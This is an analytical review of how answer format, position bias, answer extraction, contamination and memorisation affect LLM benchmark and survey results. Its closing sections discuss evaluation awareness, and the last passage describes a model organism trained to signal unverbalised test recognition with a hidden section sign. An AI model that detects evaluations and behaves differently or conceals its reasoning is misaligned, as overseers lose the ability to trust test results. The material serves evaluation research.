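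Shuffling the options removes only the effect of their order. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions, and put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Each model's average score across the positions was within 2.2 points of its score with the original order. The models succeeded because of what the options contained, which reordering doesn't change.

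The order of options also affects preferences, and the usual consistency score, the CCEI, can fail to detect this. If a model in Wang and colleagues' budget task always chose the first of the 21 splits, it would put all 100 points into the same asset in every round, whatever the returns, and still get a perfect score of 1. A weaker bias towards the top of the list, affecting only some rounds, can produce contradictory choices and lower the score. Such a bias could partly explain the small models' drop in consistency.

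On agreement scales, the order of the options may have little effect on the overall result. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-written messages distort people's opinions, reversed a scale that ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Its main measure changed only from 0.570 to 0.584. Individual answers could still have changed, though, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

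### A tendency to agree

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. They call this acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, for five survey biases, including acquiescence. They took questions from a US opinion panel, changed each in a way known to shift people's answers, and sampled 50 replies to each version. To test for acquiescence, they turned a choice between "more united" and "more divided" into the yes-or-no question "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?" Six of the nine models moved significantly towards the suggested answer, one moved away from it, and two showed no significant change.

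Reversing the order of the options gave a more mixed result. Three models shifted in the same direction as people, and four shifted in the opposite direction. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases.

Tjuatja and colleagues also altered the questions in ways that people ignore, such as adding typing errors and scrambling letters inside words. Every model changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of these alterations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, random typing errors shifted the answers to the acquiescence questions about twice as far as the "wouldn't you agree" wording did, and in the opposite direction. A shift that looks like a human bias may therefore be no larger than one caused by typing errors.

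The test's wording is also open to criticism. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* points out that "yes" is an ambiguous reply to a question that begins "wouldn't you agree", and that such negative phrasing itself influences people.

Even so, the results give some support to the idea that acquiescence was a cause of the one-way reversals in Röttger and colleagues' political experiment. GPT-3.5, one of the two models in that experiment, leaned towards agreement in Tjuatja and colleagues' test. But that test had no open-ended condition, so nobody has shown that the tendency disappears when the listed options are removed.

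### A letter with no working

Multiple-choice prompts often tell a model to reply with only a letter. A model that must start with the letter can't first write out its steps and build on them.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they may output only the answer. They gave four open models 500 ARC questions with two different prompts. The first asked for step-by-step thinking but allowed only the answer as output. The second allowed up to four short steps, followed by the letter on its own line. Average accuracy was 57.9% with the first prompt and 89.3% with the second. Both prompts listed the same options, so a researcher who compared the answer-only version with free text would have blamed the list for a loss that the output rule caused.

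Part of the 31-point gain comes from how the answer letters were extracted rather than from better reasoning. When Manik and Wang used a second program to extract the letters from the same replies, the scores were 72.9% and 92.0%, a gain of 19 points. Most of the difference between the two programs may come from one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, which tends to write long traces even when told not to. On a smaller sample of ARC questions under the answer-only rule, it scored 29.4% with the strict program and 81.9% with a lenient one. A change that large in one of four models moves the average by 13 points.

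The benefit also depends on the subject. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested eight small models on a corrected version of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. In science and mathematics, the models averaged 47.2% when they could reason first and 43.6% when they had to use a fixed answer format. In the humanities, they averaged 55.0% either way. Working through steps helps a model with calculation but does little to help it recall a fact.

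Dividing points between two assets is closer to a calculation, so a model that can't compare the returns before it answers may choose less consistently even if its preferences are stable.

### How researchers read the answer

To score a multiple-choice test, a program first has to find the letter the model chose. It can search the reply for a pattern such as "Answer: C". It can skip the reply and check which letter the model gives the highest probability as its first token. Or it can pass the reply to a second language model trained to extract answers.

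These methods can give different results for the same reply. In an example from Molfese and colleagues, a model describes deserts as dry and concludes that the most probable answer "may be C". A human reader and the extraction model xFinder interpret this as C. The pattern search finds no answer, and the first-token method returns A.

Molfese and colleagues had people judge 1,000 replies, then compared each method's results with those judgements. The scores below are Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

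| Method | Fixed answer format | Free reply | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 97.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| First-token probability | 94.1 | 74.7 | not applicable |
| xFinder (8-billion-parameter version) | 98.4 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| Second human reader | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.0 |

The methods work well when the format is rigid and get worse as the model writes more. This difference in scoring accuracy is itself a format effect, and it can change the conclusion of a comparison between short and long replies. On the full benchmark, the pattern search scored the eight models at 57.7% with a fixed format and 57.6% when they reasoned first, so reasoning appeared not to help. xFinder scored the same replies at 58.0% and 60.3%.

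Using a language model to read the replies causes other errors. Molfese and colleagues wrote 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supports one option and the last line names another. Human readers had marked such replies as containing no valid answer, but one such model, xFinder, did so in only 1.9% of cases. When a reply was ambiguous, xFinder sometimes solved the question itself, so a researcher would be crediting the tested model with xFinder's knowledge.

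The oddest case is in Manik and Wang's paper, where the copy of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had the correct answer under A in all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 99.6% and 100%. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options and repaired the prompt and the scoring program, the model scored 10% or less. Always answering A would have scored 23.8% on the shuffled version, so a preference for A can't explain both results. The first score had almost nothing to do with truthfulness, and the second probably reflects unreadable output more than false beliefs.

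Scores on free answers can be too low, because a grading program may reject a correct reply. Raman and colleagues removed the questions their program couldn't handle, then graded free answers by checking whether they matched the answer key. A correct answer in unexpected words would still count as an error, which can't happen when the model only has to choose a letter. Some of their 30 to 40 point gap may therefore come from the grading, and the correction for guessing doesn't remove that part.

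### Seven formats in one art history test

These causes can all operate at once, so broad comparisons of formats are hard to interpret. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 871 questions from Italian school exercises and US art history exams. It estimated how format affected the odds of a correct answer, adjusting for the model, the language and whether there was an image.

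| Format | Are candidate answers supplied? | Scoring | Odds relative to single-answer multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, several correct answers | Yes | Partial credit | 1.66 |
| Multiple choice, one correct answer | Yes | All or nothing | 1 |
| True or false | Yes | Share of statements | 0.94 |
| Placing given words in a text | Yes | Share of words | 0.73 |
| Filling gaps freely | No | Approximate match | 0.43 |
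| Filling gaps from a word bank | Yes | Exact match | 0.26 |
| Finding the wrong words in a text | No | Partial credit | 0.05 |

An odds ratio of 0.43 means that a model with an 80% chance of success in multiple choice would have about a 63% chance when filling gaps freely. Spinaci and colleagues conclude that models recognise correct answers more easily than they produce them, and that tests that use only one format overestimate what models can reliably do.

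The word bank result doesn't fit that account, because the models did worse when they were given candidate answers than when they had to find the words themselves. The scoring may be the reason, since the program accepted near matches in the free version but only exact matches with the word bank. The questions also differed between formats, so some formats may have had harder questions.

Individual results also point to output problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on single-answer multiple choice but 23.9% on free gap-filling, where the 12 models averaged 57%. It seems more likely that it often gave answers in a form the program didn't accept than that one of the strongest models knew so much less about Renaissance painting than the rest.

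Spinaci and colleagues asked every question a second time and required a justification of two to four sentences. In single-answer multiple choice, this lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points on average, so the large gain that Manik and Wang found on science questions didn't recur. With the word bank, individual models' accuracy changed by between −35 and +41 points on identical questions, though a request for a short justification can't have changed what they knew about art by that much.

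## Whether options call up memorised training material

The first explanation Wang and colleagues propose is recall, which can affect an answer only if the model learned something relevant in training and the listed options trigger its retrieval. Lucky guesses, position bias and scoring can change answers even to questions that weren't in the model's training data. "Memory" can mean several things here, and a test that detects one of them may miss the others.

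### Four things a model might have learned

A model might have memorised a test item's exact wording. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses "memorization" only for near-exact retrieval of a sequence of tokens, which typically fails once the wording changes more than slightly.

A model might also have memorised the answer to a test question without being able to recite the question. This differs from learning the subject, since a model trained on text about Australia can name its capital without having been trained on the quiz question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses a web search to make the same distinction. It flags a question that appears online nearly word for word, but not one for which only the relevant knowledge is online.

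Questions about opinions and preferences have no right answer to memorise, but a model might recognise the questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models accurately recalled items, could apply the scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. These results don't show that models use these abilities when answering an ordinary survey.

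Finally, a model might have learned habits for a whole type of question, such as choosing the longest option. It can apply these habits to new questions without having memorised any particular item.

| What the model has learned | Rewording the question | Replacing or reordering the options | Removing the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item's exact wording | Recall mostly fails | Recall weakens, because less of the text matches | Recall survives if the question is enough of a cue |
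| The item's answer | Recall may survive light rewording | A memorised letter fails after reordering; a memorised answer fails only if the right answer changes | A memorised letter is useless; a memorised answer still works |
| A known questionnaire | Recognition survives unless the new wording disguises the questionnaire | Recognition mostly survives, because the items identify it | Recognition mostly survives |
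| A habit for the question type | The habit survives, even on new items | Habits about options follow the new options | Habits about options disappear; habits about the story remain |

Removing the options stops a model from relying on memorised answer letters or habits about options. Everything else in the table can still affect its answers, so we can't assume that open-ended questions avoid recall.

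### How a list could act as a cue

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" appears in many texts. The same question followed by "(A) Sydney (B) Melbourne (C) Canberra (D) Perth" may appear on a single quiz page, with "Answer: C" underneath. If a model learned from that page, seeing the exact list could make it more likely to answer "C", an effect the question alone could not have. People can similarly recognise a name in a list after failing to recall it.

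A list of options can call up a memorised item only if it matches something in the training text. Wang and colleagues' menu of 21 ways to split 100 points probably matches nothing, so it can't call up a particular item. A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" appears in so many questionnaires that it doesn't identify any one of them. Lists like these might still make a reply resemble the answers that usually follow tests or surveys, but the model would be following a general pattern rather than recalling the item.

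### Picking the original out of a list

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) tests for contamination by checking whether a model can recognise items from a dataset. The model must pick the original item from a set that also includes versions with some words swapped for synonyms. All the versions mean the same, so a model that wasn't trained on the item should have little basis for choosing one over another.

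Position bias would ruin a simple version of this quiz, because a model that likes A would look contaminated whenever the original was under A. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore proceed in steps:

1. GPT-4 writes four reworded versions of each of 100 items.
2. The model takes a quiz that lists only the reworded versions, under A to D, with "none of these" under E. Any letter from A to D that it picks fewer than 20 times in 100 counts as a position it does not favour.
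3. The model takes the quiz again with the original in one of those positions, and once more for each other position it does not favour.
4. The best score across these later quizzes is the upper estimate of contamination.

The lower estimate corrects that score for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of originals the model found, and p_e is how often it picked the same letter in the quiz without originals. If a model finds 87% of the originals when they are placed at a letter it picks 8% of the time without them, the lower estimate is (0.87 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 86%.

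GPT-4's results on AG News, a collection of news articles, show why the first quiz matters. With no originals among the options, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, E 71 times and the other letters never. Putting new rewordings under B barely changed these results. When the originals were under B, it chose them 88 times. It chose the same originals 80 times under C and 75 times under D, so position made a difference even among the letters GPT-4 didn't favour.

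Golchin and Surdeanu also checked the method on contamination they created themselves. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were too recent to be in the models' original training data. They then ran the quiz on 100 items, of which the models had seen all, half or none. The table shows the upper estimates.

| Model and dataset | All 100 seen | 50 seen | None seen |
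|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87% | 49% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85% | 48% | 2% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74% | 47% | 2% |

When the models instead had to complete an item from its opening words, they reproduced at most 1% of the items, even when they had seen every item. This is the best evidence that a list of options can bring out memorised material that an open request does not.

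The quiz still differs from what Wang and colleagues suggest. Each quiz option contained a complete item, and the model was explicitly asked which one was the original. An option in a dictator game contains only a number, and the model isn't asked where it has seen that number before. Copyright filters also account for some of the gap between quiz and completion results on commercial models. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 often declined to complete an item but still answered the quiz with a letter.

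When a model has seen half of a dataset, the quiz's estimates look more accurate than they are. For GPT-3.5 on AuTexTification, the reported precision and recall imply that the model picked the original for 35 of the 50 items it had seen and 13 of the 50 it hadn't. The 15 misses and 13 false positives nearly cancelled out, giving an estimate of 48% against a true figure of 50%. The quiz can estimate how much of a dataset a model has seen, but a correct pick is weak evidence that the model has seen that particular item.

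### The same quiz with texts nobody had published

A model might also find the original by picking the version that reads most naturally or the one most similar to the others. Each rewording changes different words of the same text, so the original tends to have the most in common with the rest.

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, used a control to test for such cues. They wanted to know whether two decision models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, had memorised a published set of location descriptions. Decision models assign probabilities to a given set of labels instead of writing text. Each of 200 questions listed one published description and three copies with slightly altered coordinates and distances. For the control, the models took a second quiz built the same way from 200 descriptions that had never appeared anywhere.

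GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97% of queries, so Wongso and colleagues put the original in each of the four positions and averaged the probabilities. The original then had the highest average probability for 47.2% of both published and unpublished descriptions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Jev-1.14 preferred the original for 38.5% of published and 31.0% of unpublished descriptions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

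Without the control, 47.2% would have looked like contamination. This doesn't overturn Golchin and Surdeanu's controlled results, in which models rarely picked the originals from a dataset they had never seen. But Golchin and Surdeanu had no such control for their most striking figures, such as an estimate of 95% for GPT-4 on XSum, a set of news summaries. Newer models are also better at exploiting small differences between options, so a preference for the original is weaker evidence of contamination than it was in 2023.

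Wongso and colleagues also ran two tests for other kinds of memory. The first shuffled the labels in an image benchmark, which should lower the score of a model that had memorised their order. Four open decision models did equally well either way, while GPT-6 Luna was 1.1 to 1.5 points better with the published order. Its advantage could come from memory or from its strong position bias, and the tests can't separate the two. The second test used a published prompt for rating places on, for example, their residents' intelligence. GPT-6 Luna gave nearly every place a middling score, and its scores stayed close together under other wordings too, which suggests that it hadn't just learned to look fair on the published prompt. Its refusal rate changed more, rising from 10% to 61% in one condition when the scale was reversed.

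### What reciting an item can and can't show

Asking a model to continue a test item detects only memorisation of the exact wording. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gave models the first half of each question and had them write the second. OpenAI's models typically produced text only 20 to 25% similar to the original, while some open models reproduced questions from MMLU with more than 95% of characters correct. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three frontier models the first 35% of Korean exam questions and found no strong evidence of memorised text in their continuations. A match is hard to explain unless the model was exposed to the item, but a failure to match doesn't rule out exposure, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognise some items that they could not recite.

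A looser standard detects far more memorisation, but may overstate it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) removed content from 513 MMLU questions and had six models guess what was missing. It flagged 72.5% of the questions on average and treats this as strong evidence of memorisation. For DeepSeek-R1, however, the flags rest on partial matches, where the guess overlapped with at least half of the missing content. The model had partial matches on 76.6% of questions but never recalled the missing words exactly. A model that understands a question can often guess half the words of a plausible option, so partial overlap could reflect competence as much as memory.

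### Recasting questions to block recall

In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the cue instead. Their method, TrinEval, has a language model reduce each question to an entity, the attribute asked about and any necessary context. A question about the capital of Australia would become "Australia", "capital city" and no context. This removes the question's original wording but keeps the options, so TrinEval tests whether the wording calls up memory, not whether the options do.

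Xu and colleagues first counted an MMLU question as memorised if a model could reproduce all its options exactly after reading the question. Three models with 7 billion parameters could do this for about 6.5 to 7% of 14,006 questions. Their accuracy was 47.2% lower on these questions than on the others. If memorised options had helped the models find the answer, accuracy should have been higher.

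The result is odd, so the questions in each group need a closer look. Xu and colleagues argue that the memorised questions were fairly easy, because few of them are in MMLU-Pro, a harder selection. But more than 6,500 of the questions that were not memorised are also outside MMLU-Pro, and a fair comparison would be between those and the memorised questions. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the memorised questions differed from the rest in ways unrelated to memory.

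The paper's main claim is that models rely on rote memorisation for 19.6% of knowledge points. Xu and colleagues gave each question a memory score, based on how well the model predicts the most surprising tokens in the text, and a capability score, the probability of the right letter after recasting. They divided each score into five levels, forming a grid of 25 squares, and counted the four squares with high memory and low capability as rote. Those four squares would hold 16% of the questions if the two scores were unrelated and the questions were spread evenly, so only a few points of the 19.6% need explaining. The share was 17.3% in GSM8K, a set of open-ended school mathematics problems, and in one case it fell below 16%.

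The paper's strong negative correlations, many around −0.8, are no better as evidence. Xu and colleagues calculated them only for questions with high memory and low capability, or the reverse. Any data selected this way would show a strong negative correlation.

The memory score rose when a prompt also included the benchmark's name or other questions from it, so surrounding text does seem to act as a cue. The score stayed lower for the recast questions. Recasting hardly affected accuracy for GPT-4o and a large Qwen model. Of the questions GPT-4o got right in at least one version, it got 90.4% right in both, 5.1% only in the original and 4.5% only in the recast version. These models evidently didn't depend on the exact wording, though the test covered only about a third of the questions, those that passed a check by the same model that had recast them.

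### When a lower score only means a harder task

A score can fall after a small change for reasons other than memorisation. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, made three kinds of change to well-known benchmarks, and each relates differently to recall.

In one, GPT-4o lengthened a single option without adding hints. The table gives accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
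|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

Accuracy rose when the longer option was right and fell when it was wrong. If the models had relied on the exact text of the options, any change to that text should have lowered accuracy. The pattern instead suggests a tendency to choose long options, which was strong in the smallest model and slight in GPT-4o. The content of the list does affect the answer here, but the same effect would occur on a question too new to be in the training data.

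The second change turned each multiple-choice question into two statements, one true and one false, and required the model to judge both correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 59.5%. Zhao and colleagues chose this design to keep the difficulty similar, and blind guessing does have a 25% chance of success in both versions. But the new version is harder for a model with partial knowledge. A model that rates Paris as very plausible as the capital of France and Lyon as somewhat plausible will pick Paris from a list, but it may accept both statements as true. The 25-point drop could therefore occur without any memorised questions.

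*None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option with "none of the others" as a general way to tell reasoning from memorisation. A memorised answer then stops working, but the model also has to reject every remaining option, which is harder than recognising a good one, so a lower score doesn't necessarily show memorisation.

For the third change, Zhao and colleagues replaced names and other irrelevant nouns in GSM8K problems, which are open-ended. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 79.5% for GPT-4o and from 92.3% to 81.9% for Qwen2.5 72B. Less related words lowered accuracy more. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 83.5% to 82.0% with close substitutes and to 70.7% with distant ones. Part of the loss may not come from memory, because unusual nouns may make a problem harder to follow, but the part that does come from memory arose without answer options.

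### New stories about false beliefs

Memorisation is hard to rule out in theory-of-mind tests because the classic stories are famous and have many near-copies. Kosinski's 40 tasks were new, and an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the first versions in August 2021, shortly before the models' training data ended. A model could not have memorised their wording or answers, but it could still have learned that the character in such a story is always wrong.

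To test for that habit, Kosinski added versions in which the character has no false belief, for example because she looks inside the bag before reading the label. GPT-3-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, solved 90% of the tasks in an earlier version of the study, 60% after revisions to the stories, and 20% once it also had to get the new versions right. GPT-4 went from 95% to 75%. The older model seems to have relied largely on the habit, and GPT-4 much less so.

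Pang and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models on false-belief tasks. They predict that a model trained this way would infer a false belief even if the container were transparent. That mistake would be hard to interpret because, as Kosinski had already pointed out, a model that fails with transparent containers might simply not understand transparency.

Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) came closest to combining format with new stories in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models the original stories, versions with new names and objects, and entirely new stories that tested the same ability. On the hardest false-belief task, about what one character thinks another believes, even GPT-4's score fell well below that of children aged seven and eight when the stories were entirely new. On stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm, the larger models did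 about as well with new material as with old, so familiarity seems to have mattered only for the false-belief task.

Van Duijn and colleagues also compared closed and open questions and found "no signal", because models that did badly on one did badly on the other. But a format could lower every model's score without changing their order. The open questions also asked why a character acted as they did, which the closed ones did not. Most of the closed questions, such as where Sally will look for her ball, had a short right answer but no listed options.

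They did find one apparent format effect. GPT-3 did worse in their study than in Kosinski's, which they attributed to asking the model questions, whereas Kosinski had it complete a sentence. Neither version listed any answer options.

### Memory tied to the format of the training text

The most informative experiment on recall and format controlled what the models had read. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch and added each test item to the training text between 0 and 256 times. One test was WinoGrande, in which a model decides which of two nouns fits a gap, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big." Some items were added as complete sentences with the gap filled, and others as multiple-choice questions with the answer.

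When the test used the other format, the models did worse on items they had read than on items they had never seen. For items learned as multiple-choice questions and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. The models also did worse on slightly altered versions of items they had read. For example, changing the ending of the trophy sentence to "too small" reverses the answer.

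A list of options may therefore prompt recall best when the model learned the item with a list. Models probably encounter economic games and moral dilemmas mostly as prose, in textbooks, papers and discussions. If recall works the same way for these, an open-ended question that retells the story could be a better cue than a list of amounts, which would reverse Wang and colleagues' advice. This is speculative, because the evidence comes from small models and a test of grammar and common sense. Even the sentence version wasn't open-ended, since Wei and colleagues only compared the probabilities of the two nouns.

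PopQA, a trivia test in the same study, did use free answers. For models trained on the smaller amount of text, reading an item once was enough to raise accuracy. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) also finds that contamination affects tests without options. A single copy of the test set in the training data let a model predict the test's text better than any amount of ordinary training should allow. The advantage shrank when the model had to write long solutions or sampled its words more randomly. If free answers protect against recall, it may be because of their length, so a short answer such as "50 dollars" may offer less protection.

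The main objection to blaming the options is that a model can recall training material without them. A model that has read about the ultimatum game can recognise it from the two players and the offer, and recall what textbooks say about it. In Wang and colleagues' data, the most textbook-like answer, GPT-4o's minimum of 1 dollar, came from an open-ended question. GPT-4o could have worked this out instead of recalling it, but listed options can't have prompted it.

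No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared listed and open-ended answers on both famous and newly invented games, dilemmas or opinion questions. If options call up memorised material, listing them should change answers to a famous game more than answers to a new one with the same rules and amounts. An equal change in both would suggest a general effect of lists, such as rounding or position bias.

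## Whether the format tells a model it is being tested

Wang and colleagues' other explanation, inferred purpose, holds only if the model recognises that it is in an experiment. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, but they use the term for several different states, and their methods of measuring it often give conflicting results.

### Looking like a test and being tested

A student might paste a multiple-choice question from an old biology exam into a chatbot. The model could correctly classify the text as coming from a test, but the student only wants the answer and isn't testing the model. A researcher who asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, to see whether it refuses, is testing the model with a message that looks nothing like an exam.

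The text of a question can resemble a test, and a model can react to that resemblance without judging anything, just as it can lean towards option A regardless of its content. Judging that the question comes from a test is a further step, and judging that someone is testing the model is another. Inferred purpose depends on this last judgement.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) scores the two judgements separately. A model shows test-question awareness if it infers that a question is test-like or part of an evaluation, and evaluation-intent awareness if it infers that the user's purpose is to evaluate the model. Donnelly and colleagues gave prompts from 16 datasets to Qwen3.5-27B, an open reasoning model. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then checked a sample of the reasoning from each dataset for remarks showing either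 kind of awareness. The table shows seven of the datasets, with 200 samples of reasoning from each.

| Dataset | What the model receives | Remarks that the question is test-like | Remarks that the user is testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions with options | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions about misconceptions, with options | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| IFEval | Writing tasks with detailed instructions | 4.0% | 8.5% |
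| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench, direct | Harmful requests | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| SG-Bench, multiple choice | A list from which to pick the safe response | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| WildChat | Messages from real users | 7.5% | 9.5% |

The model often remarked that questions from exam-style sets looked like test questions, but it almost never mentioned someone testing it, and never did on MMLU. It mentioned a tester more often when responding to messages from real users, some of whom may have been testing it.

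SG-Bench comes closest to comparing formats. When models chose from a list of responses, remarks about a test question rose from 0 to 7 in 200, while remarks about a tester fell from 26 to 2. If models had inferred from the list that they were being tested, both should have risen, but the task changed along with the format. A model has more reason to wonder about a user's motives when asked to help with a crime than when asked to pick the safe response, because the second request makes clear what the user wants.

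These rates cover only what the model wrote down, so its actual awareness could be higher. Remarks about a tester are also harder to score than remarks about a test question. One of the researchers checked GPT-5.6 Terra's labels on 50 pieces of reasoning and agreed on every case of test-question awareness, but confirmed only 14 of the 18 cases labeled as evaluation intent.

### What a probe picks up

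Because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, researchers also look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from those numbers. A common type uses logistic regression:

P(evaluation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, often at the last token of the prompt. The researcher supplies prompts labelled "evaluation" or "ordinary use", and training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups. Training can exploit any difference between the groups, so if every evaluation prompt is a benchmark item and every ordinary prompt is a chat message, the probe can succeed by detecting benchmark layout.

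Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for this by varying a prompt's purpose (evaluation or ordinary use) separately from its form (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark form came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Those in casual form were the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. The ordinary prompts in casual form were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to make the ordinary prompts in benchmark form.

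Devbunova then trained two kinds of probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe's training data contained only benchmark items and ordinary chat messages, while the retrained probe's contained examples of all four combinations. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation, at one layer of the model.

| Purpose and form | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
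|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark form | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark form | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels matched the form in both combinations missing from its training data. Other layers gave nearly the same results. Devbunova also ruled out length and academic tone as explanations. The two sets used to train the standard probe had similar lengths, and the probe still labelled almost all chat messages as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same structure. DeepSeek-V3 had accidentally included answers in some of the questions it rewrote, which hid part of the effect. Before Devbunova removed them, the standard probe labelled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation.

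This is good evidence that a probe trained in the usual way can mistake a benchmark layout for an evaluation. It is less clear that the listed options matter, since GSM8K's maths problems have none and the probe still recognised nearly all the benchmark items. The 94.5% is also not clearly an error rate, because a request rewritten with options A to D does look like a test question, and a person who saw only the new version would probably take it for one.

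### What the retrained probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the retrained probe learned the underlying context once it could no longer rely on the prompts' form. But the probe could also have done well by recognising ShareGPT's typical subjects, since all the ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT, either directly or after rewriting, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The test couldn't expose this shortcut because its prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

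Writing style and length could also have separated the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 had written every ordinary prompt in benchmark form but none of the real benchmark items. The MuTual lines were shorter than the ShareGPT messages because Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe's training sets.

The perfect score on MuTual is the most suspicious result, because the first line of a dialogue, without the question or answer options, has hardly any sign of coming from a test. A probe that labels every such line as evaluation has probably learned what MuTual lines look like. Devbunova describes this set as an approximation.

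A fairer test would use evaluation prompts from a source the probe had never seen. An appendix to the paper reports a similar test on 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. The retrained probe labelled none of them as evaluation. The requests read like messages from a user with bad intentions, so the test is hard, but a probe that had learned to detect evaluation in general should have caught a few.

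### Asking the models instead

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 32 open models classify Devbunova's prompts as evaluation or ordinary use. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

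The best model reached only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, although it had scored 0.644 on a separate set of chat transcripts. Both it and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct labelled over 90% of the real benchmark items as evaluation, but they also labelled almost all ordinary requests as evaluation when these were laid out like benchmark items.

That supports the first step of inferred purpose, at least for small models when asked about testing. But the low scores overstate how badly the models did, because the MuTual lines count as evaluation too, and a model can't be expected to recognize that an isolated line of conversation came from a test. The retrained probe could label those lines correctly because it was trained on similar lines with labels.

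A probe's result can also differ from the answer the model gives. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues reworded questions from a dataset about whether a model is under its developer's oversight. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained on the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact.

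The probe may have tracked subject matter, which stays the same when a question is reworded. Nayan and colleagues also built probes from general pairs of evaluation and ordinary prompts, without training them on this dataset, and the best of those reached 0.86. Neither kind of probe can establish what a model believes, because the activations may contain information that the model never uses when it answers.

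Nayan and colleagues compared six such measures across models, and only 1 of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. A model's skill at recognising test transcripts, for example, didn't predict its score on Devbunova's prompts (a correlation of −0.18) or the strength of its probe signal (−0.11). The researchers take this as evidence that evaluation awareness is several separate abilities. It is some evidence, but most models scored close to chance on Devbunova's prompts, and scores that are mostly noise are unlikely to correlate with other measures.

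### A model trained to mark tests

To test probes for evaluation awareness, researchers need to know whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to provide this information with what they call a model organism, a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study that property.

The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a company whose models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the remarks about testing from the copy's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. In the main experiments, a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) identified the copy as one of the company's models.

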